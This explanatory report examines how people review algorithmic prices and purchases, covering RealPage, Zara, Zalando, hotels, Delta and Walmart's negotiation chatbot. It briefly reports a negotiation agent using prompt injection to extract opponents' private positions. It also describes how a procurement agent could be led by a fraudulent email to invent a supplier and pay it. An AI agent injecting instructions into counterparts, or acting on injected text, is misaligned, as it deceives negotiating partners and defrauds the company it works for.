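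The changes that work without a reviewer may matter more to renters. If auto-accept is on, a symmetrical guardrail lets rents fall as fast as they rise. The limits on competitors' data change the recommendation itself. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) points out that these limits may also make recommendations less accurate, because rental markets are local and can change quickly. Managers would then have more bad recommendations to catch.

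The institute, a nonprofit that promotes competition, doubts that making recommendations easier to refuse will lower rents much. It imagines RealPage recommending a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord could safely raise rents by 10 per cent, knowing that the others had probably received similar advice. On a $2,000 apartment, the software would recommend $2,400 and the landlord would charge $2,200. That is more than 8 per cent below the recommendation, so every landlord would count as having refused it under even the widest tolerance in the government's figures, even though rents had risen by 10 per cent.

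The example is hypothetical, and the settlement does remove some ways to coordinate rents. The Department of Justice stood by the terms in its response to eight public comments, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). But the example shows why better review by property managers might not help renters. The managers work for landlords, and a careful one would approve a high rent if competitors were likely to charge the same. The settlement restores their option to refuse, but whether they use it depends on what their employers reward. The institute therefore asked the government to keep tracking rents in the affected markets and to reopen the case if rents stay above the competitive level.

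## Shop, hotel and airline prices

Property managers allegedly had to justify refusing a recommended rent, but the people who set clearance prices at the Spanish fashion chain Zara could refuse recommendations freely. Their pay rose with the revenue they brought in, yet they overrode more than four in ten recommendations from a system that had raised revenue in a trial. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied why in *Believing in Analytics*, using records from seven clearance sales.

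### Clearance sales at Zara

A Zara clearance sale lasts ten to twelve weeks. Each week, one manager per country decides how far to cut the price of each category, a set of similar products that share a price. Prices can't go up during the sale, and once two categories reach the same price, they share a price until the sale ends. Before the software arrived, managers cut a price if the remaining stock would outlast the sale at the current rate of sales, or if the cut would merge two categories and so reduce the number of prices to set.

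The software forecasts demand and looks for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. In an invented example, a shop has 100 jumpers left. At €20 it would sell 70 and take €1,400, and at €12 it would sell all 100 and take €1,200. The shop would charge €12 under the old rule, but the software recommends €20.

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Zara then introduced it gradually elsewhere and expected managers to follow it of their own accord. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the tool but could override it. Franchise managers, who worked for other companies, could set prices however they liked. In the winter 2010 sale, they responded to the recommendations as follows:

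| Countries | Accepted | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara's own stores (34) | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchises (22) | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended cut that winter was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20 per cent.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were still following the old rule. For each extra week that a category's stock was likely to last, the share of recommendations they overrode rose by about one percentage point. The new screens still displayed the old stock figures prominently, and a rail of unsold coats is easier to notice than revenue the store might earn later.

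Workload also affected the two groups differently. With each additional price to set in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, though the evidence for the franchises is weaker. The researchers suggest that own-store managers, who all worked at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves when the job got harder, whereas franchise managers left the pricing to the software. If so, a heavier workload made own-store managers fall back on old habits, and it raised the acceptance rate among franchise managers because they reviewed less.

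### Last year's figure

Zara changed the screen to draw managers' attention to revenue. In summer 2011 it added a score from 0 to 100, which compared clearance revenue so far with the value of the initial stock at full price. This had no significant effect on acceptance. A year later, it also showed each manager their own score from the same week of the previous year, and franchise acceptance rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own stores, from the 46.4 per cent baseline. A manager could now see that a score of 43, hard to interpret alone, was down from 47 a year earlier.

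The evidence for this effect is decent, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Zara changed the screens for everyone at once, so the researchers had to compare the franchise managers with managers in the own-store countries, who had helped to design the changes. Acceptance rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had accepted the least, and fell by five points among those who had accepted the most. Some of that pattern would probably have appeared without the new screens, because people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to move back towards the average in the next. This tendency can't explain why the average acceptance rate also rose.

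Higher acceptance doesn't necessarily mean better prices. The revenue score generally improved between 2010 and 2013, but much else changed in those years, and the study doesn't test whether particular overrides lost money. The evidence that managers should have accepted more recommendations comes mainly from the pilot. Even after the second change, they accepted fewer than 70 per cent on average.

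### Two approvals at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando uses the opposite default, so the algorithm's price takes effect unless someone overrides it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

Every week, the software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. It then chooses a discount between zero and 70 per cent to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Rules limit the size of the discount and how much it can change from one week to the next.

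Category managers, who specialise in a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the result. An override can only lower the price, and the discount is the same in every country. During the period studied, overrides covered about 7 per cent of daily prices and brought in 15 per cent of revenue but only 7 per cent of profit. The overridden products therefore sold unusually well but at thin margins, as expected after a price cut.

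An override then needs a second approval, from a pricing manager responsible for the country. Pricing managers approve or reject whole groups of products, sometimes thousands at a time, without considering individual prices. They check only whether the overall discount level fits the country's business constraints.

Suppose a category manager submits 2,000 discounts and types 70 per cent instead of 7 for one pair of boots. The mistake raises the average discount in the batch by only 0.03 percentage points, so the pricing manager won't see it. The pricing manager would probably notice if the category manager raised every discount by ten points. The second approval therefore checks the country's total discounts but not the price of the boots. Zalando could truthfully say that two people approve every override, although at most one of them has looked at the price.

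The other 93 per cent of prices take effect without an override. An average product category contains about 39,000 products, and category managers pick out the ones where they see room for improvement.

### Blocking the overrides

Zalando ran two experiments in which it blocked overrides at random and let the algorithm's price stand. The first was a cautious pilot that included only the half of overrides that the company's own forecasts predicted would do worst on profit margin compared with the algorithm's price. The pilot covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Category managers didn't know about it, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour.

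The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries, including products that nobody had tried to override. In the treatment group, Zalando blocked every override regardless of its predicted quality.

| Effect of blocking | First experiment: overrides predicted to be poor | Second experiment: overridden products | Second experiment: all products |
|---|---|---|---|
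| Price | +30% | +14% | −0.3% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −5.5% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |

The 237 per cent increase is less impressive than it looks because it started from a small profit. The researchers split these products into two halves by predicted quality, and one half was making an overall loss with the overrides in place.

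Category managers can only cut prices, so blocking their overrides kept prices higher and reduced sales in both experiments. In the first, most of the discounts had been too large, and Zalando earned more by selling fewer clothes. The second experiment also blocked good discounts. Blocking reduced profit by 32 per cent among the better-ranked half of the overrides and appeared to increase it by about 10 per cent among the worse half, though the 10 per cent estimate could easily be due to chance. Overall, the second experiment showed no clear effect on profit, but revenue from the overridden products fell.

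Huelden and colleagues think the guardrails explain how an algorithm could predict that a person's price would be better than its own. Suppose a warm November leaves Zalando with too many winter boots (an invented case). The algorithm predicts that a 40 per cent discount would be best, but the guardrail allows an increase of only ten percentage points a week, so it goes from 10 to 20 per cent. A category manager who knows the season is lost goes straight to 40 per cent, the discount the algorithm predicted would be best but wasn't allowed to choose.

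Many poor overrides probably result from applying the same discount in every country. If boots are selling well in Norway and badly in Italy, a 40 per cent discount in both countries needlessly reduces the profit margin in Norway. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices did vary more between countries. Interviews at the company suggested that some managers distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked.

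The researchers propose using the ranking to block the worst overrides and let the rest through. In the vending-machine experiment, limiting workers to two overrides made them choose their own best ones, whereas under this proposal software would choose. But the ranking relies on the same forecasts the managers are supposed to correct. A manager who knows about a trend that isn't yet in the data may propose a discount that looks terrible under the forecast. The experiments show that the ranking works on average, but it could still block some of the most valuable overrides.

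The experiments also lasted only two weeks, too short to measure whether clothes left unsold at a higher price later needed a deeper discount. They didn't test the second approval either. The study doesn't report how often pricing managers reject a batch, or whether prices are better when they do.

### Hotels that rarely respond

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies hotels where a price stays the same if nobody does anything, unlike at Zalando, where it changes. A European company that advises hundreds of hotels on prices gave the researchers about 14 months of data from nine of them, mostly in resorts. The hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and pricing took up a small part of the manager's week.

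The software recommends a price for each room type on each arrival date, and the recommendation changes about once a week. Managers changed the price about once every 35 days. They copied the recommendation exactly in 84 per cent of price changes in the main sample, which covers rooms whose previous price had matched the software's, and in about two thirds of changes in the full data.

Managers were even more likely to copy large changes. If the recommendation had moved by more than 10 per cent, they copied it 95 per cent of the time. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to managers' limited time. Accepting recommendations takes one click, while entering a different price means opening another screen and typing it in. By their explanation, a busy manager doesn't bother with a small change but deals with a large one in the quickest way, by accepting the recommendation.

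This creates a conflict of interest between the hotel and its adviser, even though both want the hotel to earn more. The adviser uses its clients' results to win new clients, and its software can change prices without effort. The adviser therefore wants more frequent price changes than the manager has time for, and can get them by exaggerating its recommendations. Suppose a room costs €100 and the software's information supports a price of €110. If the software recommends €112, the manager is more likely to respond, but if the manager copies it, the price will be €2 too high.

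Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommended price changes were about 1.2 times as large as the software's information justified, as in this example. They had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from managers' behaviour. When managers typed in their own price, it moved by only about 0.72 per cent for each 1 per cent change in the recommendation, as if they were allowing for some exaggeration. Managers who dislike large price changes might behave similarly, so the estimate depends on the researchers' model being roughly right.

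The model also estimates what full automation would achieve. It assumes that lost profit grows with the square of the pricing error, so a price that is wrong by 10 per cent loses four times as much profit as one that is wrong by 5 per cent. Compared with never changing a price, the managers' decisions reduced these losses by only 1 to 3 per cent. Letting the software set every price would reduce them by 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel, or about 18 per cent on average. These are percentages of the loss from wrong prices, and the percentage gain in revenue would be much smaller.

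About 80 per cent of the benefit would come from changing prices more often. By the model's estimate, the manager had well over half of the relevant information in most of the hotels, such as knowing that the chef was on leave, but rarely had time to use it. Full automation would discard that knowledge. The researchers didn't estimate the effect of an arrangement like Zalando's, in which the software's price takes effect unless a manager overrides it. Some pricing companies sell a version of this arrangement that works like auto-accept for rents.

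According to *The hotel still owns its price. It just stopped setting it*, an opinion piece in Hospitality Net, acceptance "runs close to universal". The piece offers no data, but its claim may still be compatible with the study. Over 35 days, a hotel in the study received about five new recommendations for a room and responded to one. If 84 per cent of responses are exact copies, the manager accepts 84 per cent of the recommendations they act on and about 17 per cent of all recommendations, and a vendor could honestly advertise the first figure.

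Hospitality Net also discusses systems that change prices automatically and treat a lack of response as acceptance. It reports that American judges have dismissed lawsuits accusing casino hotels of coordinating prices through shared software, partly because the hotels were free to reject the software's prices. That freedom can affect the outcome of a court case even if nobody at the hotel ever uses it.

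### Two sellers and an algorithm

All these companies had already chosen their software. In a laboratory experiment, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, 2025) tested whether people would let an algorithm set their prices, and how doing so would affect those prices. The 300 participants played in pairs as competing sellers. In each round, both chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices were the same. No customer would pay more than 4. Participants played five games, each with a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round.

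One group set its own prices. Another could delegate all decisions to an algorithm at the start of each game. The third could get the algorithm's advice as a pre-filled price that they could change.

The algorithm had learned to keep prices high by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4 as long as the other seller does, which earns each of them 120 a round. A seller who undercuts it at 3 gets every customer and earns 180, but the algorithm then charges 1 until a round in which the other seller does too. Both earn 30 in that round, and the algorithm goes back to 4. A seller who undercuts and then charges 1 in the next round therefore earns 210 over the two rounds, instead of the 240 from staying at 4.

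On average, 82 per cent of participants chose to take the algorithm's advice when they could override it, compared with 53 per cent who delegated to it when delegation was binding. This fits the earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people are more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust. Both groups used the algorithm less as they gained experience.

If both sellers had always followed the algorithm, every customer would have paid 4. The average price customers paid was far lower:

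| Group | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Binding delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Advice with overrides | 2.09 | 2.22 |

People without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high together. In the delegation group, often only one of the two sellers used the algorithm, and the other undercut it. In the advice group, one seller usually undercut the other early on, and the other followed the algorithm's advice to punish them. The algorithm recommended returning to a price of 4 once both sellers had charged 1, but participants didn't follow that advice often enough.

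Judged by profit, the overrides were mistakes, since the group that could override earned the least, but they benefited customers. A company that judges overrides only by profit, as Zalando and the researchers who studied the hotels did, would try to eliminate overrides like these. The game is much simpler than a real market, and its participants played for only about €19 each. But it suggests that giving people the final decision can disrupt price coordination even when they aren't trying to protect customers.

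### Who sets a Delta fare

Airlines are harder to study because they publish little about how they set fares. The US airline Delta has said more than most, largely because politicians asked. In autumn 2024 it disclosed that it was using AI for a small part of its domestic bookings, and likened the technology to a "super analyst" that helped its staff. By July 2025, according to the travel site The Points Guy, the system covered about 3 per cent of domestic routes, and Delta aimed for about 20 per cent by the end of the year. Fetcherr, an Israeli company, supplied the software.

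Three senators feared that Delta would use Fetcherr's product to charge each passenger the most that person would pay. In its reply, *Delta responds to misinformation around AI pricing*, Delta (2025) denied using, testing or planning individual prices based on personal data. It called the product a "decision-support tool" and said that its analysts "oversee and fine-tune the recommendations".

The letter doesn't say how they do this. It says Delta has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. If the total were 20 million, and the fares were spread evenly over its routes, 3 per cent would be 600,000 fares, which would take 167 hours to approve at one second each. Analysts can't have examined each one regularly. "Oversee and fine-tune" could mean guardrails, exception review or batch approval, which would catch very different errors. Delta didn't say how many recommendations analysts changed,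 or whether an analyst had to approve a new fare before it went on sale.

Other accounts suggest it may not always have waited. Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, a post on his travel blog, recalls that Delta began by letting Fetcherr's system control a small share of its domestic seats within tight constraints. At its investor day in November 2024, the airline also presented a plan to combine two traditionally separate jobs, setting a grid of fares and deciding which of them remain available, by generating one price for each shopping request. A person can't approve a price in the time between a customer's click and the search results. Constantin (2026), in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*, describes other airlines using AI to reprice seats in real time.

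In November 2025, 24 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, complaining that the airline had answered none of the senators' substantive questions (Office of Rep. Chuy García, *Reps. García, Nadler Lead House Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Delta CEO*, 2025). They also said that Delta eventually wanted to use the technology for all its pricing. In August, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had said that his department would investigate any airline that used AI to set individual fares, PYMNTS reported.

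Bastian returned to the subject on a podcast in August 2026. In the remarks Leff quotes, Bastian said smarter decisions could lift Delta's profit margin from 10 to 15 per cent over several years, mostly through lower costs. He preferred the term "augmented intelligence" because the technology would make Delta's people better at their jobs. Leff interprets Delta's plans in his headline as a different price for every passenger, but Bastian does not say this in the quoted remarks. Leff accepts that Delta's current system uses aggregated market data, but argues that the airline avoided the question of where it was heading by describing what it was already doing.

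In December 2026, Delta faced a proposed class action over its fares, according to *New lawsuit filed against Delta Air Lines alleging use of AI* (Sachs, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Delta used AI models from Fetcherr and the travel technology company Sabre to build customer profiles and show passengers different fares, despite promising that its own website and app have the lowest prices. Delta again denies having set individual prices based on personal data, according to *Delta Air Lines Hit With Class Action Over AI-Driven Ticket Pricing* (Focal News, 2026).

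The dispute has so far been mostly about whose data goes into a fare, which is a separate question from who approves it. Delta's denials would still be true if no analyst saw any of its fares, as long as it set them from anonymous data.

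## Supplier negotiations, purchase orders and invoices

A shop can change a price the next day, but once it has agreed to buy something, the supplier has a claim on its money. Companies therefore divide purchase approval among several people, as they did long before they had planning systems. These approvals exist largely to prevent theft and accounting errors, and do less to ensure that the company buys the right things at a good price.

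### From request to payment

Suppose the supermarket that stocks the lasagnes wants 40 new shopping trolleys at €120 each (the figures are invented). In a large company, the purchase might need six approvals.

| Step | Who approves | What they should check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Whoever controls the store's budget | Whether the store needs the trolleys |
| Supplier and terms | Buyer | Price, delivery date and payment date |
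| Purchase order | A manager with a high enough spending limit | Whether to commit the money |
| Delivery | Staff who receive the goods | Whether 40 undamaged trolleys arrived |
| Invoice | Accounts department | Whether the bill agrees with the order and the delivery |
| Payment | Someone authorised to release money | Whether it is going to the right account |

Once the supplier has accepted the order, later approvals can stop the company from paying an incorrect invoice, but they can't undo a bad purchase.

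A spending limit is the largest purchase a person may approve alone, and it usually rises with rank. If a store manager can approve up to €1,000 and an area manager up to €10,000, the €4,800 order for trolleys goes to the area manager. At the US National Archives, most employees with purchase cards could spend up to $3,500 at a time in the 2024 fiscal year, and a few could spend $5,000 or $10,000. These figures come from NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), which an accounting firm conducted for the agency's inspector general.

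Such limits apply to one purchase at a time. An order for 24 lasagnes costs €60, which any store manager could approve. But a chain that places 10,000 orders of that size a week spends €600,000 without an area manager reviewing any of them. Whoever configures the ordering software may control more money than most managers can approve.

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that nobody controls all the steps needed to steal from the company or hide a mistake. A buyer who could also register suppliers, confirm deliveries and release payments could invent a supplier and pay it. Separating those duties means the buyer would need an accomplice. The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), from the Center for Audit Quality, an American policy organisation with close ties to the audit profession, adds that two people are less likely to make the same error. If each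 misses one error in ten and they check independently, only one in a hundred gets past both, but one in ten still does if the second person signs because the first has signed.

Before paying, the accounts department compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check known as three-way matching. If 38 trolleys arrive and the supplier bills for 40, the comparison shows a difference of €240. Software does this well, and a company can have it send staff only the invoices that don't match, which is a form of exception review. But a match proves only that the documents agree. If a wrong case size leads the store to order 24 cases of lasagne, the supplier delivers and bills for 24 cases, so the €480 invoice matches.

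Matching also requires a purchase order to check the invoice against. The Municipality of Anchorage's *Controls Over Non-PO Payments* (2026) found that some departments had bought goods and services without one, even when the amount required competitive bidding. The city has already received the goods by the time such an invoice arrives.

### What the law requires

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires companies listed in the United States to have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions happen "in accordance with management's general or specific authorization" (statute as reproduced by the Federal Reserve). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). Most large listed companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls.

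An area manager's signature on the trolley order is a specific authorisation. A general authorisation can be a standing rule, so the statute doesn't seem to require a person to approve every purchase. A rule that lets software reorder lasagne within set limits could qualify, provided management has approved it and can show that the software follows it.

Companies still have good reasons to put people at these points. Dividing the work among employees with different jobs makes theft harder, and each approval records a name that an auditor can follow up. The law requires only the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs, so companies have some choice about where to use people's time.

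The controls that Sarbanes-Oxley covers protect the accuracy of the accounts. If the chain pays twice the market price for its trolleys and records the purchase correctly, the accounts are still accurate, so a clean audit is weak evidence that anyone questioned the price.

Auditors have a strict standard for judging whether a review was real. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013) summarises an alert from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors. A signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review worked. The auditor should find out which differences the reviewer investigated and what the reviewer concluded, and consider whether the review covered individual items or only totals. The auditor also may not assume that a control works just because no errors have turned up.

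Inspectors had often found fault with auditors' work in these areas, so even professionals may accept a signature too readily. The public learns little from the tests because a listed company reports whether its controls are effective, not how many orders its managers rejected.

### How carefully people approve

No one seems to have published measurements of how often managers reject purchase orders or invoices, or of how many planted errors they would catch. The closest evidence comes from audits of American public bodies, and most of it concerns purchase cards. These cards are unusual because governments introduced them to reduce checking. In the federal pilot programme, staff bought small items directly from local suppliers, "bypassing procurement officers entirely", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. The main human check often comes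 after the purchase, when an approving official reviews the monthly statement.

At the National Archives, the auditors tested 49 high-risk purchases out of 11,153. In 11 cases, the agency couldn't adequately document that it had received and accepted the goods. The bank also rejected purchases from unusual types of merchant unless an office at the agency had first added that type to the employee's account. In 19 of the 24 such purchases tested, the office had approved the request without enough information to judge whether it was necessary. The employee could then keep buying from that type of merchant until the office removed it, and the agency had no process for removing it.

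In two other cases, the approving official hadn't approved the monthly statement by the bank's "auto-close" date. The name suggests that statements go through unless an official objects. The inspector general recommended closer monitoring of these approvals in 2019, and the agency still hadn't acted on the recommendation in August 2025.

The auditors deliberately chose risky purchases, so these numbers don't show how common the problems are. The same applies to HHS OIG's *The Office of Intergovernmental and External Affairs’ Purchase Card Program*, which found problems with 44 of 50 hand-picked purchases at an office of the US health department. USPS OIG's *Controls Over Purchase Card Facility Repairs*, which covers more transactions, found that Postal Service staff had not kept supporting documents for 252 of 890 card payments for repairs (28 per cent) and that 33 of 40 managers processed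 payments in batches. Someone may have reviewed the missing documents before they were discarded, but auditors can no longer check.

Order splitting shows more clearly how an approval can fail. One cardholder at the Archives paid the same merchant twice, one minute apart, for a single truck shipment. The payments were $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, each within the cardholder's $5,000 limit, but they totaled $5,794.71.

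Auditors keep finding split purchases. Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) reports instances among city employees, and its *Procurement Card Purchases* (2026) reports apparent ones among school employees, although most school employees followed the rules. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, auditors identified 701,000 potential split purchases worth almost $800 million in data for 2018, about a tenth of the department's 7.1 million card transactions that year, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The auditors didn't examine these purchases in detail, and two purchases from one supplier can be innocent.

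The costliest example comes from Yale's medical school, where an employee, Jamie Petrone, could authorise purchases below $10,000 without anyone else's approval. By 2013, she was ordering computers and other electronics and shipping them to a company that resold them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty*. She kept the orders below the limit and wrote on internal forms that the equipment was for particular medical studies. The thefts came to $40 million, which would take more than 4,000 orders of that size. A judge sentenced her to nine years and one month in prison, according to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022).

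Each order had the required approval because Petrone herself was authorized to give it. A rule that totaled her orders by month, or compared them with the department's normal purchases, would have been more likely to expose the pattern than inspecting any single order.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases. According to the accounting firm PBMares's summary of the study, a lack of controls accounted for 33 per cent of cases, managers overriding controls for 19 per cent and a lack of management review for 18 per cent. Management review uncovered only 13 per cent of the frauds, but organisations that used it had median losses 55 per cent lower than those that didn't. Some of that difference may exist because careful organisations also take other precautions. The study also can't include undiscovered frauds.

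### Bargaining by chat

The same shortage of time affects how buyers negotiate the terms of a purchase. Saving 1.5 per cent on a €20,000 contract yields €300, which probably doesn't justify a day of a buyer's time. Large companies have many such contracts, and Walmart has used a chatbot from the software company Pactum to negotiate some of its own since 2021.

Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how Pactum's chatbot negotiates with suppliers. The customer and Pactum's negotiation experts first set targets for price, delivery, payment dates and quality, then decide which trade-offs the chatbot may make among them and which limits it may never cross. The chatbot asks the supplier's representative questions to find out which terms matter most to them, and looks for the deal that is best for the customer while still giving the supplier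 something it wants. When Walmart announced its pilot, Chain Store Age reported that agreed terms would go into the company's records automatically.

Suppose the chain buys trolleys and repairs for €20,000 a year and pays after 30 days. It wants a 3 per cent discount and will pay as early as day 20 in return. The supplier is short of cash and tells the chatbot that prompt payment matters most. They agree on a 3 per cent discount and payment after 20 days. The chain saves €600 a year, and paying earlier costs it about €55 if its cost of capital is 10 per cent a year.

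The important human decision is how much a change in payment date is worth in price, which people set before the chatbot starts negotiating. If someone in finance gets this wrong, the chatbot can make the same bad trade with every supplier while staying within the approved limits.

Suppliers would also benefit from knowing the limits. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One successful agent used prompt injection, meaning text written to make another model follow its instructions, to trick opponents into revealing their private positions. Those negotiations were part of a competition and don't show that anyone has done this to Walmart. But a supplier that learned the limit could demand exactly that, and no guardrail would stop the deal. To notice, a company would have to track how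 often its agreements end up right at the limit.

Part of Pactum's pay depends on the deals it negotiates. In 2021 it charged an annual licence fee of $120,000 plus either a quarter of the first year's gains, less the licence fee, or $600 to $6,500 per successful negotiation. At a saving of 1.5 per cent, a customer needs a $40,000 contract to recover even the $600 fee in a year. A fee per agreement rewards Pactum for mediocre agreements too, which is another reason for customers to set their own limits carefully.

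### The Canadian pilot

Walmart's three-month pilot of a negotiation chatbot in Canada involved 89 suppliers and five buyers, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain's *Here's How Walmart Used an AI Chatbot to Automate Supplier Negotiations*. The pilot covered things the company uses itself, such as trolleys and vehicle services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of suppliers, against a target of 20 per cent, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 per cent on the spending it negotiated.

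Accounts of the pilot differ on which group of suppliers the 64 per cent refers to. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the Association for Supply Chain Management (ASCM), applies it to the suppliers that participated, which would mean 57 agreements if there were 89 of them. ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing Harvard Business Review, applies it to 100 suppliers that Walmart invited, which would mean 64. ASCM also reports that Walmart extended payment terms to 35 days on average, while ProcureCon Supply Chain says it extended them by 35 days. For a supplier previously paid after 30 days, ASCM's version would add five days to the wait and ProcureCon's would add 35.

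The published results include no comparison group, so they don't show what a human buyer would have achieved. For many of these suppliers, the realistic alternative was probably no negotiation.

Two later figures, agreement with 68 per cent of suppliers and average savings of 3 per cent, are often repeated but hard to confirm. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* traces both to a press release from Pactum. Gizmodo reports that Darren Carithers, a Walmart senior vice-president, also gave Bloomberg the 68 per cent figure, so Pactum's customer backs that number. Gizmodo credits the 3 per cent figure to Bloomberg too, but Fox Business's *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes it to Pactum. No outside party appears to have audited either number.

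The 68 per cent also measures how many suppliers agreed, not how many deals a person at Walmart approved. Suppliers may have agreed because the offers were good or because they didn't want to annoy an important customer. Three quarters of them reportedly told Walmart that they preferred the chatbot to a person, but they may have said so for fear of annoying the company.

### Who signs

Companies using such software have made different choices about final approval. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), an article from MIT's logistics centre, distinguishes assisted, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous negotiation, with examples of each.

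| Company | What the software does | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|
| A multinational utility | Flags contract renewals and drafts the contract | Before anything goes to the supplier |
| Maersk, the shipping group | Negotiates prices with suppliers | An expert approves the final agreement |
| Walmart | Negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods | In advance, through guardrails |
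| Advanced Micro Devices, the chipmaker | Marks up contracts such as non-disclosure agreements | In advance, through guardrails |

Maersk's expert can catch a bad deal that stays within every limit. For example, the supplier may have just lost its best drivers, a possibility nobody considered when setting the limits. But the expert sees the deal only after the software and the supplier have agreed. Rejecting it would disappoint a supplier that may have spent days negotiating, so a reviewer with vague doubts will be tempted to sign. Maersk hasn't published how often its experts refuse a deal or how long they spend on each one.

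The Walmart replenishment deals that Revilla and Saenz describe have no human acceptance rate to measure. An audit of a random sample of agreements would provide equivalent evidence, but Walmart doesn't seem to have published one.

Low value is the most obvious reason to leave such deals to software, because a mistake costs less than a buyer's time. But a low price doesn't always mean low value, and a €5 seal is a poor candidate if a factory stops without it.

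When a company automates many similar negotiations, it can compare each agreement with hundreds of others and notice, for example, that freight prices have crept up. If nobody makes that comparison, the software can repeat the same mistake across many agreements. Pactum has said that its software can negotiate with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once.

How easily a deal can be reversed may matter most. If the chain agrees a poor price for tinned tomatoes for three months, it can renegotiate the next quarter. A five-year maintenance contract for its fridges could cost no more per month but be much harder to escape. Low-value contracts therefore need a limit on length as well as price.

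In an interview with Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum, the chatbot's vendor, accepted that strategic suppliers and major contracts need human judgement, but argued that buyers never have time to negotiate with most other suppliers. Those suppliers had no careful human review for the chatbot to replace.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Walmart was still using Pactum for payment terms and price discounts in July 2026, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Walmart has disclosed little about how much its agents may do alone. In a May 2025 article on its strategy for agents, Walmart (2025) wrote that it was "carefully evaluating" which actions were suitable for agents to carry out on their own and which still needed human approval.

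On its customer page, *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, the vendor Pactum credits the industrial group Honeywell with more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations. It also claims that SUEZ, the water and waste company, eliminated 80 per cent of manual reviews when handling purchase requests. Pactum doesn't report how many bad requests now go through unreviewed. Pactum's *Capture savings* adds that customers can set different limits by region or business unit and that anything outside them goes to a person, but it doesn't give any amounts.

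Newer products cover more of the steps that companies traditionally separate. In October 2026, the software company Levelpath launched Ranger, which it says can run purchasing from request to payment, including supplier registration and invoice matching. *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that people keep oversight of "selected decisions". Microsoft's agents for its Business Central software can handle invoices from end to end, according to ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), an article that a firm that installs the software issued. Finance managers have to decide which steps a person must still approve.

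That decision affects separation of duties. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can undo decades of financial controls by putting them all under one identity. Such an agent could register the invented trolley company, order from it, confirm the delivery and pay the bill, perhaps because of a single fraudulent email. Giving each step to a different agent would help if each could access only the systems it needed for that step. But if all the agents run on the same model, they may all act on the same fraudulent email, and the company loses much of the protection it gets from two people rarely making the same error.

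None of these disclosures states the largest order an agent may place without human approval, or how often people approve an agent's proposals. An agent needs a cap on its total spending per supplier and per day as well as a limit on single orders. In one minute, the cardholder at the Archives made two purchases that together exceeded the limit, and software could place hundreds of orders in that time.

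## Language-model agents that buy, stock and set prices

Unlike a program that orders lasagne using only stock counts and past sales, an agent that runs a whole shop also works from messages. It may answer customers, look for suppliers, place orders and set prices, so anyone who can write to it can influence what it buys and what it charges.

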